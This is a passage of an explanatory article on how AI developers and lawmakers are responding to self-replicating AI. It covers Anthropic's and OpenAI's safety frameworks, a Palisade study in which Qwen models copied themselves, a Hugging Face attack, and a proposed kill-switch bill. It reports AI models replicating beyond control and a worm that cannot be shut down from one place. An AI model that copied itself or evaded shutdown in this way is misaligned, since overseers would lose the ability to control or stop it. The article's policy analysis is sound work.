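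The demotion has probably changed less in practice than it suggests. Anthropic already applies ASL-3 protections, which include security controls, to its models because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, so restoring the old trigger might add little for those models. Thresholds also bind Anthropic less than they used to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

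OpenAI made its change in April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category. The *Preparedness Framework* defines research categories as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The company said it was still working out the threats and how to test for them.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported this change as the addition of new categories for models that could replicate themselves or hide their abilities. Palisade describes the same change as a demotion. Both are right in a way. The 2023 version had tracked a broader category called model autonomy, and the 2025 version gave replication its own category but no longer allowed it to hold up a release.

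Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially with autonomous replication. OpenAI's reason, the lack of a good way to measure replication, is also weaker than it was in 2025, because Palisade's study provides a public test of the whole sequence.

OpenAI's other rules fill part of the gap. Hacking is still a tracked category, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards. But a model reaches that level by finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Palisade's Qwen models copied themselves with far less skill, so models like them would fall below that threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet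 legal duties, covers the broader risk of loss of control. OpenAI names the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules it answers to.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies don't apply to Alibaba's Qwen models, the only ones that copied themselves in the study. Stronger rules at the two companies would help keep Claude or GPT weights from escaping, but would not stop a criminal from building a worm around Qwen.

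### How officials and companies responded

Palisade had been trying to reach officials well before the study. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that about a year and a half earlier, his team had briefed staff in Congress and the administration that AI agents able to hack on their own were coming. But the attack on Hugging Face and new, more capable models prompted the responses that followed in the summer of 2026.

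On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI could use the rewrite to make replication a tracked category. When it rated Astra two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

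In Congress, the Republican Nathaniel Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026), the bill would let US authorities order the shutdown of AI systems they consider a significant threat to public safety.

Such an order would have worked against the July agents, because OpenAI ran them on its own computers. It would do much less against a worm like the one Palisade demonstrated, which can't be shut down from one place. The owners of the hacked machines might not even know they had anything to shut down. An order could still reach cloud companies if investigators knew which machines to name, so such a law would depend on the monitoring that Ladish wants.

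OpenAI has since published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which draws on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In it, the company asks governments to require developers, services that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for work on old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. These proposals are close to the priorities of Watkins and Woźniak. OpenAI says proposals for pacing AI development will follow, which are closer to Ladish's concern.

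The duty on hosting services could matter most for self-replication, since a large model has to run on somebody's GPUs and the host may be the first to notice it. The duty on users is harder to apply. A company can patch its servers, but the owner of a cheap TV box usually cannot fix its software, so a rule for household devices would have to bind the manufacturer.
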